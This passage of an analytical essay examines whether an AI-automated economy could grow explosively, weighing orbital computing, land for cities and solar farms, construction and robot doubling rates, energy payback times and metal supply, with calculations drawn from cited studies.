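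Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects SpaceX to build a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal requires thousands of launches a year, but regulators have cleared about 145, which could carry about 1 GW of satellites. In four independent cost models, computing in orbit costs from about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as computing on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's licence, but SpaceX also warns in its own share prospectus that orbital computing may never become commercially viable.

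Old satellites also pollute the atmosphere with particles of aluminium oxide when they burn up. Van Berkel cites a simulation by American government scientists in which 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C. A 1 TW fleet would produce 280 times as much. Astronomers object to a sky full of bright satellites, and collisions could fill the most useful orbits with debris. The FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

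The critics are probably right about the next ten years. ABI Research's *Number of Active Data Centers in Space* (2026) forecasts at most 1.54 GW of data centres in orbit by 2035, less than 3% of what data centres on the ground use today. But when critics argue about cost, they mostly compare computing in orbit with computing on Earth using cheap power. Turyshev points out that American data centres often have more trouble getting a grid connection than paying for energy. If governments rationed waste heat, power on the ground could also become expensive, and companies might pay more for computing in space.

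### When launches from Earth would not be enough

Higher prices on the ground would not reduce the mass that has to be launched. With satellites that last five years, maintaining 20 PW in orbit would take 560 million launches a year, or 18 every second. If each rocket burned about 1,000 tonnes of methane, the fuel alone would release about 1 PW of heat, 50 times present energy use. Factories would also have to make 56 billion tonnes of satellites a year, about 30 times the world's steel output.

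Low orbit would also be a poor place for so much equipment. A panel that converts 30% of sunlight into electricity absorbs about three watts for every watt it delivers, and all of that energy leaves the satellite as heat. At an altitude of 600 km, about a quarter of the heat from a panel standing edge-on to the Earth would reach the planet, so each watt of computing would send the Earth about 0.75 watts. That is trivial for 1 TW of computing, but for 20 PW it would come to nearly 30 W/m². Low orbit also lacks room for 20 PW. Even panels packed solidly into the ring around the Earth between 500 and 1,000 km up, where SpaceX plans to fly, could generate only about 9 PW.

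An off-world economy of that size would have to be much farther away and make most of its equipment from material in space. The Moon is the nearest source. Its soil contains plenty of silicon, aluminium and iron, and escaping its gravity takes about one twenty-second of the energy needed to escape the Earth's. Because the Moon has no air, electric launchers could throw cargo directly off its surface. Lunar factories could make the panels and radiators, which account for most of the weight, while chips, which are hard to make, could still come from Earth. There would be enough raw material, since 280 billion tonnes is about 4% of the mass of Eros, one of the larger near-Earth asteroids.

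The switch to lunar material would probably have to come somewhere between 1 and 100 TW. At 1 TW, an operation of 77 launches a day would be huge but imaginable. 100 TW would require 7,700 launches a day, and 280 million tonnes of old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere each year unless operators recycled them in orbit. Satellites that lasted 20 years instead of five would cut both launches and discarded mass by three-quarters.

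Explosive growth would leave little time to make that switch. If governments capped the warming from waste heat at 1 °C, reactors could supply about 660 TW. At 30% growth a year, the world would reach that limit in about 13 years, and the next year's growth would require another 200 TW. Launching the equipment for that from Earth would take 28 million launches that year, or about 77,000 a day, close to the number of airline flights now. Unless lunar factories that could build more of themselves were already running by then, growth in energy use would have to slow or depend on reflecting sunlight.

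## How much land there is for buildings and solar farms

Machines on Earth need land, and so do the solar panels that power them. Erdil and Besiroglu counted only the land for cities, and rounded their estimate of how much urban land could grow from 67-fold up to 100-fold. The rounding matters because 100 times their 1.5 million km² of urban land is 150 million km², which is more than all the land on Earth, including Antarctica (149 million km²).

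### What counts as urban land

The figure of 1.5 million km² is reasonable, but other definitions give anything from a third of that to nearly three times as much. *How much of the world's land has been urbanized, really?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2014) separates three measures that people often confuse. In 2010, towns and cities, including their open ground, covered close to 3% of the world's land outside Antarctica and Greenland. The built-up area covered 0.65%, and surfaces that water can't soak through, such as roofs and asphalt, covered 0.45%.

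Estimates of urban land still vary widely, despite better satellites. In *Large disagreements in estimates of urban land across scales and their implications*, Chakraborty, Venter and colleagues (2024) compared eight global maps for 2019 or 2020 and found totals between 0.52% and 2.07% of land. The average was 0.95%, or 1.27 million km², so Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is well within the range. The maps differ most for the latest years, when the images are sharpest. Images that show details 10 metres across can distinguish gardens from roofs, so each team has to decide whether to count gardens as urban. One map includes parks and street trees, another excludes them, and the map with the lowest total leaves out roads.

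The World Settlement Footprint, the map with the lowest estimate, now has a version updated every six months. It shows settlements, excluding roads, covering 0.6% of land in January 2026, according to the European Space Agency's *Tracking urban expansion in hazard-prone areas* (2026). At the high end, Gurney, Aslam and colleagues drew wide boundaries around cities and their suburbs in *The urban share and regional composition of global greenhouse gas emissions*. These areas covered 2.06% of land in 2022 and contained 59% of the world's people and 77% of its economic output.

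The smallest total, from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), is half a million km² of built-up area, or 63 m² per person. It counts only the ground that buildings occupy. The data come from a European Union project that estimates what fraction of each 10-metre square is built up. According to *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (2026), the project's main images date from 2018 and it extrapolates later years from past growth, so the total for 2025 is partly a forecast.

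The areas in the table depend heavily on the definition used. Where a source gives only a percentage, the area is calculated by assuming about 134 million km² of land outside Antarctica.

| What the figure counts | Urban land (million km²) | Headroom within 100 million km² of habitable land | A hundredfold rise, as a share of all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole extent of cities, 2010 (Liu and colleagues) | 4.0 | 25 | 270% |
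| Cities with suburbs, 2022 (Gurney and colleagues) | 2.8 | 36 | 185% |
| Urban and built-up land (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 1.5 | 67 | 101% |
| Average of eight maps, 2019–20 (Chakraborty and colleagues) | 1.3 | 79 | 85% |
| Settlements without roads, 2026 (ESA) | 0.8 | 125 | 54% |
| Sealed surface, 2010 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.6 | 170 | 40% |
| Ground under buildings, 2025 (UN DESA) | 0.5 | 200 | 34% |

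A hundredfold rise in urban land fits into the habitable land only under the narrow definitions, which are a bit misleading here because buildings need roads, yards and car parks around them. If the number of buildings rose a hundredfold and the spaces between them stayed the same, cities would take up a hundred times the area given by the wide definition. The narrow figures would be right only if builders packed the new buildings much closer together.

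### How fast cities spread

Urban land nearly tripled between 1985 and 2015, averaged across the three longest satellite records that Chakraborty and colleagues examined. That is about 3.5% a year, with individual records ranging from 2.5% to 4.7%. The land covered by buildings grew by about 2.2% a year from 1975 to 2025, based on UN DESA's figures, while the population doubled. Part of the growth has little to do with population, since built-up land in rural areas doubled even though the number of people there grew slowly or fell, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in *World's constructed areas expanding twice as fast as the population since 1975* (2025).

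Forecasts of urban growth have a mixed record. In 2011, *A Meta-Analysis of Global Urban Land Expansion* predicted 1.5 million km² of new urban land by 2030, an area nearly the size of Mongolia. That would have roughly tripled the 2000 total and required growth of almost 4% a year. The three long records show growth of about 2.4% a year between 2001 and 2015. The satellite series the forecast relied on shows growth of only 5.5% in total over that period, but it is a poor guide because it classes a 500-metre square as urban once 30% of it is built on or paved, and doesn't register any later building there.

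Newer projections are lower. *Hotspots of disagreement across global urban land projections until 2100* (van Vliet, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing models project, on average, a 112% increase in urban land between 2020 and 2100, or 0.9% a year. The projections vary widely, most of all for sub-Saharan Africa, where the average is roughly an eightfold rise. At 0.9% a year, a hundredfold expansion would take about 490 years, and even at 3.5% it would take about 135. These projections assume that economic growth continues at ordinary rates. If output grew by 30% a year and urban land grew at the same rate, urban land would increase tenfold in nine years.

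### What new cities would replace

The next table divides up the Earth's land in round numbers, based mainly on figures from Our World in Data. Other sources differ by several million km² on some categories, especially on where pasture ends and desert begins.

| Type of land | Million km² | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 39 | 26% |
| Pasture and rangeland | 35 | 23% |
| Desert, bare rock and other barren land | 28 | 19% |
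| Cropland | 16 | 11% |
| Ice | 16 | 11% |
| Shrubland and wild grassland | 12 | 8% |
| Urban land | 1.5 | 1% |
| Lakes and rivers | 1.5 | 1% |

The "habitable" land in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is the 105 million km² that is neither ice nor barren. Very little of it is spare, because farms use about half and most of the rest is forest.

A tenfold urban expansion would take 13.5 million km² of new land. About 60% of the land that cities have taken over since 1970 was productive farmland, according to UN DESA, because people founded most cities where the soil was good. If that pattern continued, cities would take about 8 million km² of farmland. If "productive farmland" means cropland, that is half the world's total, and losing it would cut harvests badly unless yields rose a great deal. Farmers would also clear new fields to replace those they lost. If they replaced all of them, and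 the other 5.4 million km² for cities also came from wild land, forest and shrubland would shrink by about a quarter.

A 67-fold expansion of cities would leave no fields, pastures or forests, so it would be possible only if people learned to feed eight billion without farmland. If governments kept all the present farmland and forest, cities could spread only over shrubland and wild grassland, and could grow about ninefold. Opening up barren land as well would raise the limit to 28-fold.

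### How much room a machine economy needs

Those figures assume that an economy with 100 times the output would need 100 times the urban land. Most urban land today consists of houses, gardens and streets, which machines don't need. Human demand for housing is also limited as long as the population stays roughly the same. People in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand have 143 m² of built-up area each, according to UN DESA. Giving everyone in the world that much would take 1.2 million km², only 2.3 times the present total.

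The machine workers' computers would take up little land. Meta is building a data-centre campus in Louisiana that will draw 2 gigawatts at first, and perhaps 5 later, on about 9 km². Even at 2 gigawatts, that is 220 W/m². A hundred copies of today's economy would have 350 billion machine workers, and on Binder's central assumptions their computers would draw 32 TW. At the Louisiana campus's initial density, they would fit on 0.15 million km², a tenth of present urban land.

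Heavy industry is compact too. The Gwangyang steelworks in South Korea makes about 20 million tonnes of steel a year on roughly 20 km². At that density, a hundred times the world's steel output would need 190,000 km², slightly less than the area of Great Britain. Steelmaking takes around 20 billion joules per tonne, so the plant uses about 630 watts per square metre of land.

| Use of land | Power used per m² | Land needed to use 1 TW |
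|---|---|---|
| All urban land today | 13 W | 75,000 km² |
| Data-centre campus at 2 GW | 220 W | 4,500 km² |
| The same campus at 5 GW | 550 W | 1,800 km² |
| Large steelworks | 630 W | 1,600 km² |

The first row overstates how intensively cities use energy, because it counts all 20 TW that people use as urban, including the fuel in ships and tractors.

Other parts of industry need more room. Mines cover about 0.1 million km² worldwide, according to satellite maps, so a hundredfold rise in mining would disturb 10 million km², about the area of Canada, or more if ores became poorer. Most warehouses, ports and light factories also spread out much more than a steelworks. If they occupy a tenth of urban land today, which is only a guess, a hundredfold rise at the same density would take 15 million km².

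Another way to estimate the land needed is to compare Singapore with Australia. In UN DESA's ranking of 510 cities with more than a million people, Singapore is the 42nd densest and Perth is last, with fewer than 2,000 people per km². Brisbane, Melbourne and Sydney are all in the bottom 50. Singapore produces about $550 billion a year on 740 km², or $740 million per km², roughly ten times the average for the world's urban land, even though the eight maps class only 54% of it as urban on average. If all 7.7 million km² of Australia produced as much per km² as Singapore, Australia's output would be about 50 times the world's present output.

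By that measure, a hundredfold rise in world output would need an area twice the size of Australia, or about ten times present urban land. This agrees with the guess from warehouses and factories, although neither estimate is very solid. Singapore imports nearly all its food, fuel and metal from farms, gas fields and mines in other countries, which the world as a whole can't do.

Data centres and many factories could also save land by being built several storeys high, though removing the heat would be the main difficulty. The Louisiana campus will already release more heat per square metre than the ground receives from sunlight on average (185 watts).

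Deserts and shallow seas could also take some of the expansion. ESA's images show New Cairo spreading across the Egyptian desert over the last ten years, and Singapore has increased its land area by about a quarter since the 1960s by filling in the sea. Water less than 200 metres deep covers about 27 million km² worldwide, nearly as much as all the barren land. Desert cities need water from elsewhere, and land made from the sea is expensive, but an economy with cheap energy and robot builders could probably overcome both problems. So a shortage of building land probably wouldn't stop a hundredfold rise in output, even though a hundredfold rise in urban land is impossible under most definitions of urban land.

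### The ground that solar farms take

Builders can't stack solar panels the way they stack floors, because the upper panels would shade the lower ones. The land needed for solar farms is therefore much harder to reduce than the land needed for buildings.

Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, measured the land that solar farms really use. They outlined 736 American farms on satellite images, more than 90% of all the large ones that companies had built by 2019, and compared each area with the electricity the farm had generated. The median farm with fixed panels produced 447 megawatt-hours a year per acre. Dividing by the hours in a year and the 4,047 m² in an acre gives the average power per square metre:

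$$\frac{447{,}000{,}000\ \text{Wh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}\times4{,}047\ \text{m}^2}\approx12.6\ \text{W/m}^2$$

Farms whose panels turn to follow the Sun produced 394 megawatt-hours per acre a year, or 11.1 W/m². Each panel generates more than a fixed one, but the rows have to stand farther apart.

These figures cover only the panels and the equipment beside them. At Copper Mountain 3 in Nevada, the panels occupy 945 acres of a 1,375-acre site. If three-quarters of a typical site is usable, the whole site produces 8 to 9.5 W/m². But panels have improved since 2019, and new farms' output per acre rose by a quarter to a third in the eight years before that, so 10 W/m² is a fair round figure. It is also close to the result of Li, Kalnay and colleagues' simulation of the Sahara, in which 9 million km² of solar farms produced 79 TW, or about 9 W/m².

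Solar farms could produce several times as much power from the same land as they do now. Panels cover only 40 to 50% of the ground in farms where they are fixed, and 25 to 40% where they turn to follow the Sun. Developers leave gaps because land is cheap and shaded panels waste money. If land became scarce, they would close the gaps. A sunny desert receives 250 to 280 W/m² of sunlight, averaged over the year. If panels covered all the ground, converted 20 to 25% of that sunlight to electricity, and lost 15 to 20% of their output to heat, dust and wiring, they would deliver 40 to 60 W/m².

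Nuclear power needs far less land. An American nuclear station typically has about one gigawatt of capacity on 3 km², or roughly 300 W/m², and Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant fits 8.2 gigawatts onto 4.2 km², nearly 2,000 W/m². Uranium mines add to the land needed, but not enough to change this conclusion. The next table gives the land each source would need, in millions of km². For comparison, the Earth's total surface is 510 million km².

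| Multiple of present energy use | Average power | Solar farms as built now (10 W/m²) | Close-packed panels in deserts (50 W/m²) | Nuclear stations (300 W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 TW | 2 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 200 TW | 20 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2 PW | 200 | 40 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 20 PW | 2,000 | 400 | 67 |

At the density of today's solar farms, supplying all the energy people use now would take 2 million km², more than Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for all the world's urban land. Supplying ten times as much would take 20 million km², more than all the world's cropland. Solar farms covering all the land on Earth would supply about 75 times present energy use, compared with about 340 times if the panels had no gaps between them.

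Even if packed closely, solar panels supplying 100 times present energy use would cover 40 million km², more than the 28 million km² of barren land that exists. Covering all of that land with close-packed panels would supply at most 70 times present use, and some of it is cold or mountainous. Panels in darker places would need more room.

The comparison overstates how much land solar farms would need, because they would not have to replace the energy that burning fuel wastes. A hundredfold rise in useful energy would need about a third as much land, either 67 million km² of ordinary solar farms or 13 million km² of close-packed ones. The close-packed farms would cover an area about half the size of the world's barren land, which seems feasible if people accept the effects on the climate.

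### One stock of land for both

Taking the smaller of the two headrooms, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, would be correct if energy took no land. But an economy that runs on solar farms has to fit both the farms and the cities into the same space. On the paper's assumption that both grow in step with output, present output needs 1.5 million km² for cities and 20/*p* million km² for energy, where *p* is the power density in watts per square metre. (One watt per square metre is the same as one terawatt per million km².) If *A* is the available land in millions of km², then

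$$\text{room for output}=\frac{A}{1.5+20/p}$$

With 100 million km² of habitable land and present solar farms, the headroom is 100/3.5, or about 29-fold. Counting the land for energy cuts the paper's 67-fold headroom by more than half.

The table gives the result for other choices. In the last column, all farmland and forest stay as they are, which leaves 41.5 million km² of barren land, shrubland, wild grassland and existing cities. The "compact" cities produce ten times as much per square kilometre as today's cities, about the same as Singapore.

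| How the economy builds | Room for output on all habitable land | Room for output if farmland and forest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and solar farms as now | 29 | 12 |
| Cities as now, close-packed panels | 53 | 22 |
| Cities as now, nuclear stations | 64 | 26 |
| Compact cities, close-packed panels | 180 | 75 |

The rows with close-packed panels are optimistic because they are based on desert sunshine everywhere. In the last row, the panels take up nearly three-quarters of the land, so making cities even more compact would help only a little.

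Some land can serve two purposes. Buildings cover half a million km², and panels on all their roofs might produce 15 TW, though chimneys, shade and unsuitable slopes would probably reduce that to about 5 TW. Some farmers already grow crops or graze sheep between rows of panels, and most of the ground around wind turbines is free for other uses. These arrangements help most while energy use is a few times the present level, partly because panels dense enough to supply 50 W/m² leave hardly any light for crops.

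If output grew 30% a year, it would reach the lowest limit in the table, 12-fold, in about nine and a half years, and the 29-fold limit in about 13 years.

The limit on heat also affects which land people could use. Nuclear stations take the least land but add the most heat. People would miss bright desert least, but solar panels there warm the planet more than panels on dark ground, most of which is forest or farmland. Floating panels would take no land and add almost no heat, so the open sea becomes more attractive as the economy grows.

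## How fast the power plants and factories could be built

If output grew 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, it would rise 100-fold in 17.6 years and 1,000-fold in 26.3. If energy use grew at the same rate, the first year would add 6 TW to the 20 TW people use now. In 2025, energy use rose by about 0.3 TW.

### What the world builds now

Solar power is growing fastest. The world added a record 664 GW of panels in 2025, bringing the total above 3 TW (Casey, 2026, *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*). These figures are for output in full sun. Night, cloud and winter reduce average output to about 15% of that, so the panels added in 2025 will supply about 100 GW. A 30% rise in the useful energy people get from all sources would take about 1.9 TW, nearly 20 times as much.

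The total was about 230 GW at the end of 2015, so it has grown by about 29% a year for ten years. An energy industry can therefore grow at close to the explosive rate for a decade. American aircraft factories grew even faster in wartime, from about 6,000 planes in 1939 to 86,000 in 1943. But both industries drew their steel, machines and workers from an economy many times their size, which the economy as a whole can't do.

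Solar construction has slowed. BloombergNEF, a research firm, cut its forecast for 2026 from 649 GW to 556 GW in November, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). Most of the cut was in China, where developers must now sell their power in competitive auctions instead of receiving fixed payments. Another firm, GlobalData, expects annual additions to fall for the first time since 2018 and recover from 2027 (Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026)). The IEA forecasts 3.6 TW of new panels between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026)). That is about 600 GW a year, slightly less than in 2025.

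The slowdown is happening because many grids have more power at midday than anyone wants to buy. Factory capacity has little effect, since factories can already make more than 1,000 GW of solar panels a year. An economy full of machines would use the midday surplus.

The table shows how long solar power would take, at two rates of growth, to supply 10, 100 and 1,000 times present energy use. It doesn't account for limits on land or for panels wearing out.

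| Multiple of present energy use | Average power | Years at 29% growth (the past decade) | Years at 14% growth (the IEA's forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 TW | 24 | 46 |
| 100 | 2 PW | 33 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 20 PW | 42 | 81 |

None of these levels can be reached unless the factories expand. If the world kept adding 664 GW of solar panels a year and each panel lasted 30 years, their total capacity would level off at 20 TW in full sun, or about 3 TW on average.

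Other parts of the energy system are slower to build. The IEA estimated in 2023 that new grid lines often take 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, compared with 1 to 5 years for a solar or wind farm. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years on planning and permits before construction began in 2023. A nuclear reactor takes 5 or 6 years to build in China, and often more than 10 in Europe and the United States. The nuclear industry connected only about 30 GW a year to the grid at its peak in the mid-1980s.

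### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

These are the rates of an economy that depends on human workers and has ordinary demand for power. Binder used US input-output tables, which record purchases between industries, to estimate how fast machines could expand without those limits. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) describes his method.

An industry's output can replace materials that other industries use up, replace worn-out equipment, or add new equipment. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, the flows balance when

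$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* the materials needed per unit of output, *D* the replacement of worn-out equipment and *B* the stock of equipment and buildings. The largest *g* that satisfies this is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate of growth an economy can sustain with given methods if it reinvests everything.

A made-up economy with only one industry shows how it works. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of worn-out machines, and requires 75 cents' worth of machines. The remaining 45 cents can buy new machines, so

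$$g=\frac{1-0.50-0.05}{0.75}=0.6$$

This is a continuous rate, like interest that compounds at every moment. At a rate of 0.6, a quantity grows 82% in a year and doubles in 1.2 years (0.69 divided by the rate). The threshold of 30% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.26.

Binder did the same calculation for 398 American industries and got a growth rate of 0.61 a year, assuming that machine labour is free and factories keep their present hours. Running the factories around the clock, as in a war, raises the rate to 0.85. Including the cost of robots and computers lowers it only to 0.79, because they are a small part of the equipment an economy needs. If they cost ten times as much as he assumes, the rate is 0.46 and the economy still doubles in a year and a half.

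He then makes three corrections. The first doubles the equipment that mining needs, to account for poorer ores and costlier energy. The second accounts for construction time. A factory that takes two years to build ties up materials that a fast-growing economy could use elsewhere, and a two-year wait for all buildings would cut the rate from 0.79 to 0.49. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but he notes that most factories take one to two years.

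The third correction accounts for consumption. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how people weigh spending now against having more later, and gets a rate of 0.32. The table adds each correction to those before it. Its last row comes from a separate calculation, in which the economy runs entirely on solar electricity and reinvests everything.

| Economy | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Years to 100-fold | Years to 1,000-fold |
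|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for explosive growth | 0.26 | 2.6 | 17.6 | 26.3 |
| Machines replace all workers | 0.79 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Mining and energy also cost more | 0.70 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| Construction also takes time | 0.59 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| People also consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| All-electric economy on solar power | 0.48 | 1.4 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

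So Binder's claim that a fully automated economy could double in about a year follows from his tables, but it depends on fossil fuels more than the corrections suggest. When he replaces them with solar farms and four hours of battery storage at the costs expected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45. With nuclear power, it falls to 0.50. Both rates are well below the 0.70 he gets by making mining more expensive, and neither includes construction delays.

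The 0.48 in the table comes from a later version that also removes offices and other things only human workers need. That version gives 1.15 with present energy sources, so switching to solar more than halves the rate. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and more batteries would slow growth further.

An economy that reinvested only half its output would grow roughly half as fast. The solar economy would then grow at a continuous rate of about 0.24, or 27% a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth. At that rate, output would rise 100-fold in 19 years, close to the 20 years that Erdil and Besiroglu allowed. Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into the dollar value that the threshold refers to, so such a small gap is weak evidence that growth would fall below the threshold.

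If the solar economy reinvested everything, it would very soon reach the limits on land and heat. If people kept building cities and solar farms as they do now, output could grow 12-fold without taking farmland or forest, and the economy would reach that level in about five years.

### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many houses, shops and restaurants, and too few machine-tool factories. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take the United States to reach the right mix if people kept consuming as much as they do now.

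Machinery and metal production could double within months, because these industries are small today and the rest of the economy can supply them. Electricity production would take longest to double, because it is a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. With factories running around the clock, electricity production would double in 2.4 years if construction took no time. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

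Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but most of it is either in use or is housing, which wouldn't help build factories.

If every later doubling also took 2.3 years, energy output would reach 100 times its present level after 17 years and 1,000 times after 25. This is close to steady growth of 30% a year. This rough extrapolation probably overestimates the speed of growth, because Part 2 keeps present methods of producing energy, including fossil fuels.

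The pace of construction also depends on the starting point. Part 2 begins on the day when machines can do every job, with investors ready to act. Binder accepts that investors might hesitate at first, but he also expects the economy to have moved towards automation before then.

### Older methods and cheaper machines

An automated economy would replace methods that suit human workers. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, without inventing anything new, this change could let the economy grow at a rate of 1 to 2 a year, doubling every four to eight months.

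Part of the gain comes from leaving out offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments and so on, and part comes from building cheap machines that wear out quickly. A machine that lasts 30 years is worth buying in a slow-growing economy, but if output doubles every year, the machine will be a tiny part of the total for nearly all of those years.

The most surprising gain comes from old technology. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, which raises output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed to make a tonne of steel. Binder found that the von Neumann rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. If robots made labour cheap again, some methods from 1947 would be better than today's. He compared 97 products across five sets of tables and used the model to find the cheapest method for each.

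This is clever, but I trust it less than Part 1. The model can include an old steel mill only together with all of that mill's purchased inputs, and for many goods the comparison depends on prices adjusted for 70 years of inflation. Binder is more confident about leaving out the offices than about the rest.

Part 3 also explains why construction time matters more as growth speeds up. Suppose that equipment could produce its own value *k* times a year, but that new equipment starts working only after a delay of *τ* years. The growth rate then satisfies

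$$g = k\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With a one-year delay, making the equipment ten times as productive (raising *k* from 0.8 to 8) only about triples growth, from 0.49 to 1.6 a year. To reach growth of 1 to 2 a year, Part 3 assumes that regulators cause no delay and that robots match the fastest construction times anyone has achieved.

### How fast robots could multiply

The number of robots would also have to grow. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in two ways how soon that number could double.

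The first way compares what factories produce in a year with what they cost. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) If all that added value were new factories, the total stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think very capable AI managers could make this two to four times faster, cutting the doubling time to a year or less.

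The second way is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and as well as the best people, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. Binder assumes a price of $30,000 and gets six weeks.

But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot. Owners normally spread a factory's cost over about ten years, and if the number of robots doubled every year, the price of each generation would have to cover much more of it. Allowing for this, Davidson and Hadshar estimate one to two years, or about one year if AI also replaces the engineers and managers.

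Both methods roughly agree with Binder, but the first is a simpler version of his and came partly from him, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, but in Part 2 it passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In most industries they looked at, production has to double one to five times before costs halve. Extending this pattern across a billionfold rise in the number of robots cuts the doubling time from a year to a few days in their cautious case, a few hours in the middle one, and less than a second in the aggressive one. The last figure is absurd and shows how unreliable such an extrapolation is. They treat days or weeks as the practical limit, since fruit fly populations can double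 in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

### How soon a power source repays its energy

Energy sets a limit of its own on growth, because it takes energy to build a power plant. The energy payback time is the energy used to build the plant divided by the power it delivers:

$$T=\frac{E}{P}\qquad\qquad g\le\frac{1}{T}$$

If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, *T* is ten days. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, their number could not grow faster than 10% a day.

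Today's solar farms repay their energy in about a year. In Binder's tables, a solar-powered electricity industry takes 1.6 years, counting everything its suppliers use, which limits its growth rate to 0.64 a year. Every other industry he examined can replace itself much faster. Iron and steel plants, for example, can do so with about three weeks of output.

By the same formula, an energy industry growing at a rate *g* has to use a share *gT* of its output to expand itself, which leaves less energy for other uses. At 30% growth a year, that share is 26% if the payback time *T* is one year and 41% if it is 1.6 years. Explosive growth on today's solar technology would require diverting that much energy for decades.

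Solar panels take a long time to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to withstand at least 25 years of weather. Binder therefore designed a solar power system that lasts only one year. The panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over fields, containing two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll the film and fix it to the ground with steel staples. The film weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel.

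Making a square metre of this film takes 4.1 million joules, and in a sunny place it delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night. The film alone repays its energy in

$$\frac{4.1\times10^{6}\ \text{J}}{40\ \text{W}}\approx100{,}000\ \text{s}$$

or a little over a day. Most of the energy goes into the rest of the system: cables, converters, 1,000 km of aluminium power line and batteries that store energy in iron. With all of these, the payback time is about 10 days, or about 3 if every material took only the minimum energy that physics allows.

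Building the factories that make the parts also takes energy, and materials take time to pass through them. When Binder includes both, the system can double in 16 days. Even with delays of up to 12 days at every step of the supply chain, it would still double in about a month or less.

The design assumes a good deal:

- Robots do all the mining, manufacturing and installation, at any hour.
- Perovskite panels turn 25% of sunlight into electricity and survive a year outdoors, although nobody yet makes such panels in large numbers.
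- The batteries last a year too. Researchers have tested the catalyst they need for only hundreds of hours.
- Factories work just in time, so that parts hardly ever wait.
- Nobody has to apply for a permit or buy the land.

Binder worked out the design with help from an AI model, and the individual numbers could easily be wrong. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to raise the payback time back to several months, so a much faster solar power system seems physically possible.

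If the system takes 10 days to generate the energy used to build it, replacing it every year takes only about 3% of its output. The amount of material is a bigger problem. Enough of these systems to supply 6 PW would contain 164 billion tonnes of iron, about a century of present production, and robots would have to recycle or replace all of it every year.

Cheap energy would not make the whole economy double in weeks either. When Binder sets the cost of energy to zero in his tables, the growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel become the slowest things to reproduce. So a better solar panel could remove the slowdown caused by giving up fossil fuels, but growing much faster than that would also require better factories.

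### Whether there is enough metal

Binder also calculated how much of each element his solar power system would need. The table compares some of these amounts with reserves and with the larger known resources. Quantities are in millions of tonnes, except in the last column, which gives the power at which the system would use up the reserves.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1 PW | Needed for 6 PW | Reserves | Resources | Reserves run out at |
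|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | – | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 540 | 6.3 | 90,000 or more | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | – | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 260 | 1,550 | 140 | 350 or more | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 880 | 5,270 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 TW |

Caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite, would run out first, at only three or four times the power people use today. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and Binder thinks engineers could design a perovskite without caesium. Ordinary silicon panels need neither, but most use silver, about 10 tonnes per gigawatt. At that rate, the world's silver reserves would run out once panels supplied around 10 TW of average power. Manufacturers have begun to replace the silver with copper.

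Nearly all the nickel is in the batteries, so a different kind of battery would avoid the problem. A single zone of the Pacific floor also holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel in lumps of metal, though nobody mines them commercially yet.

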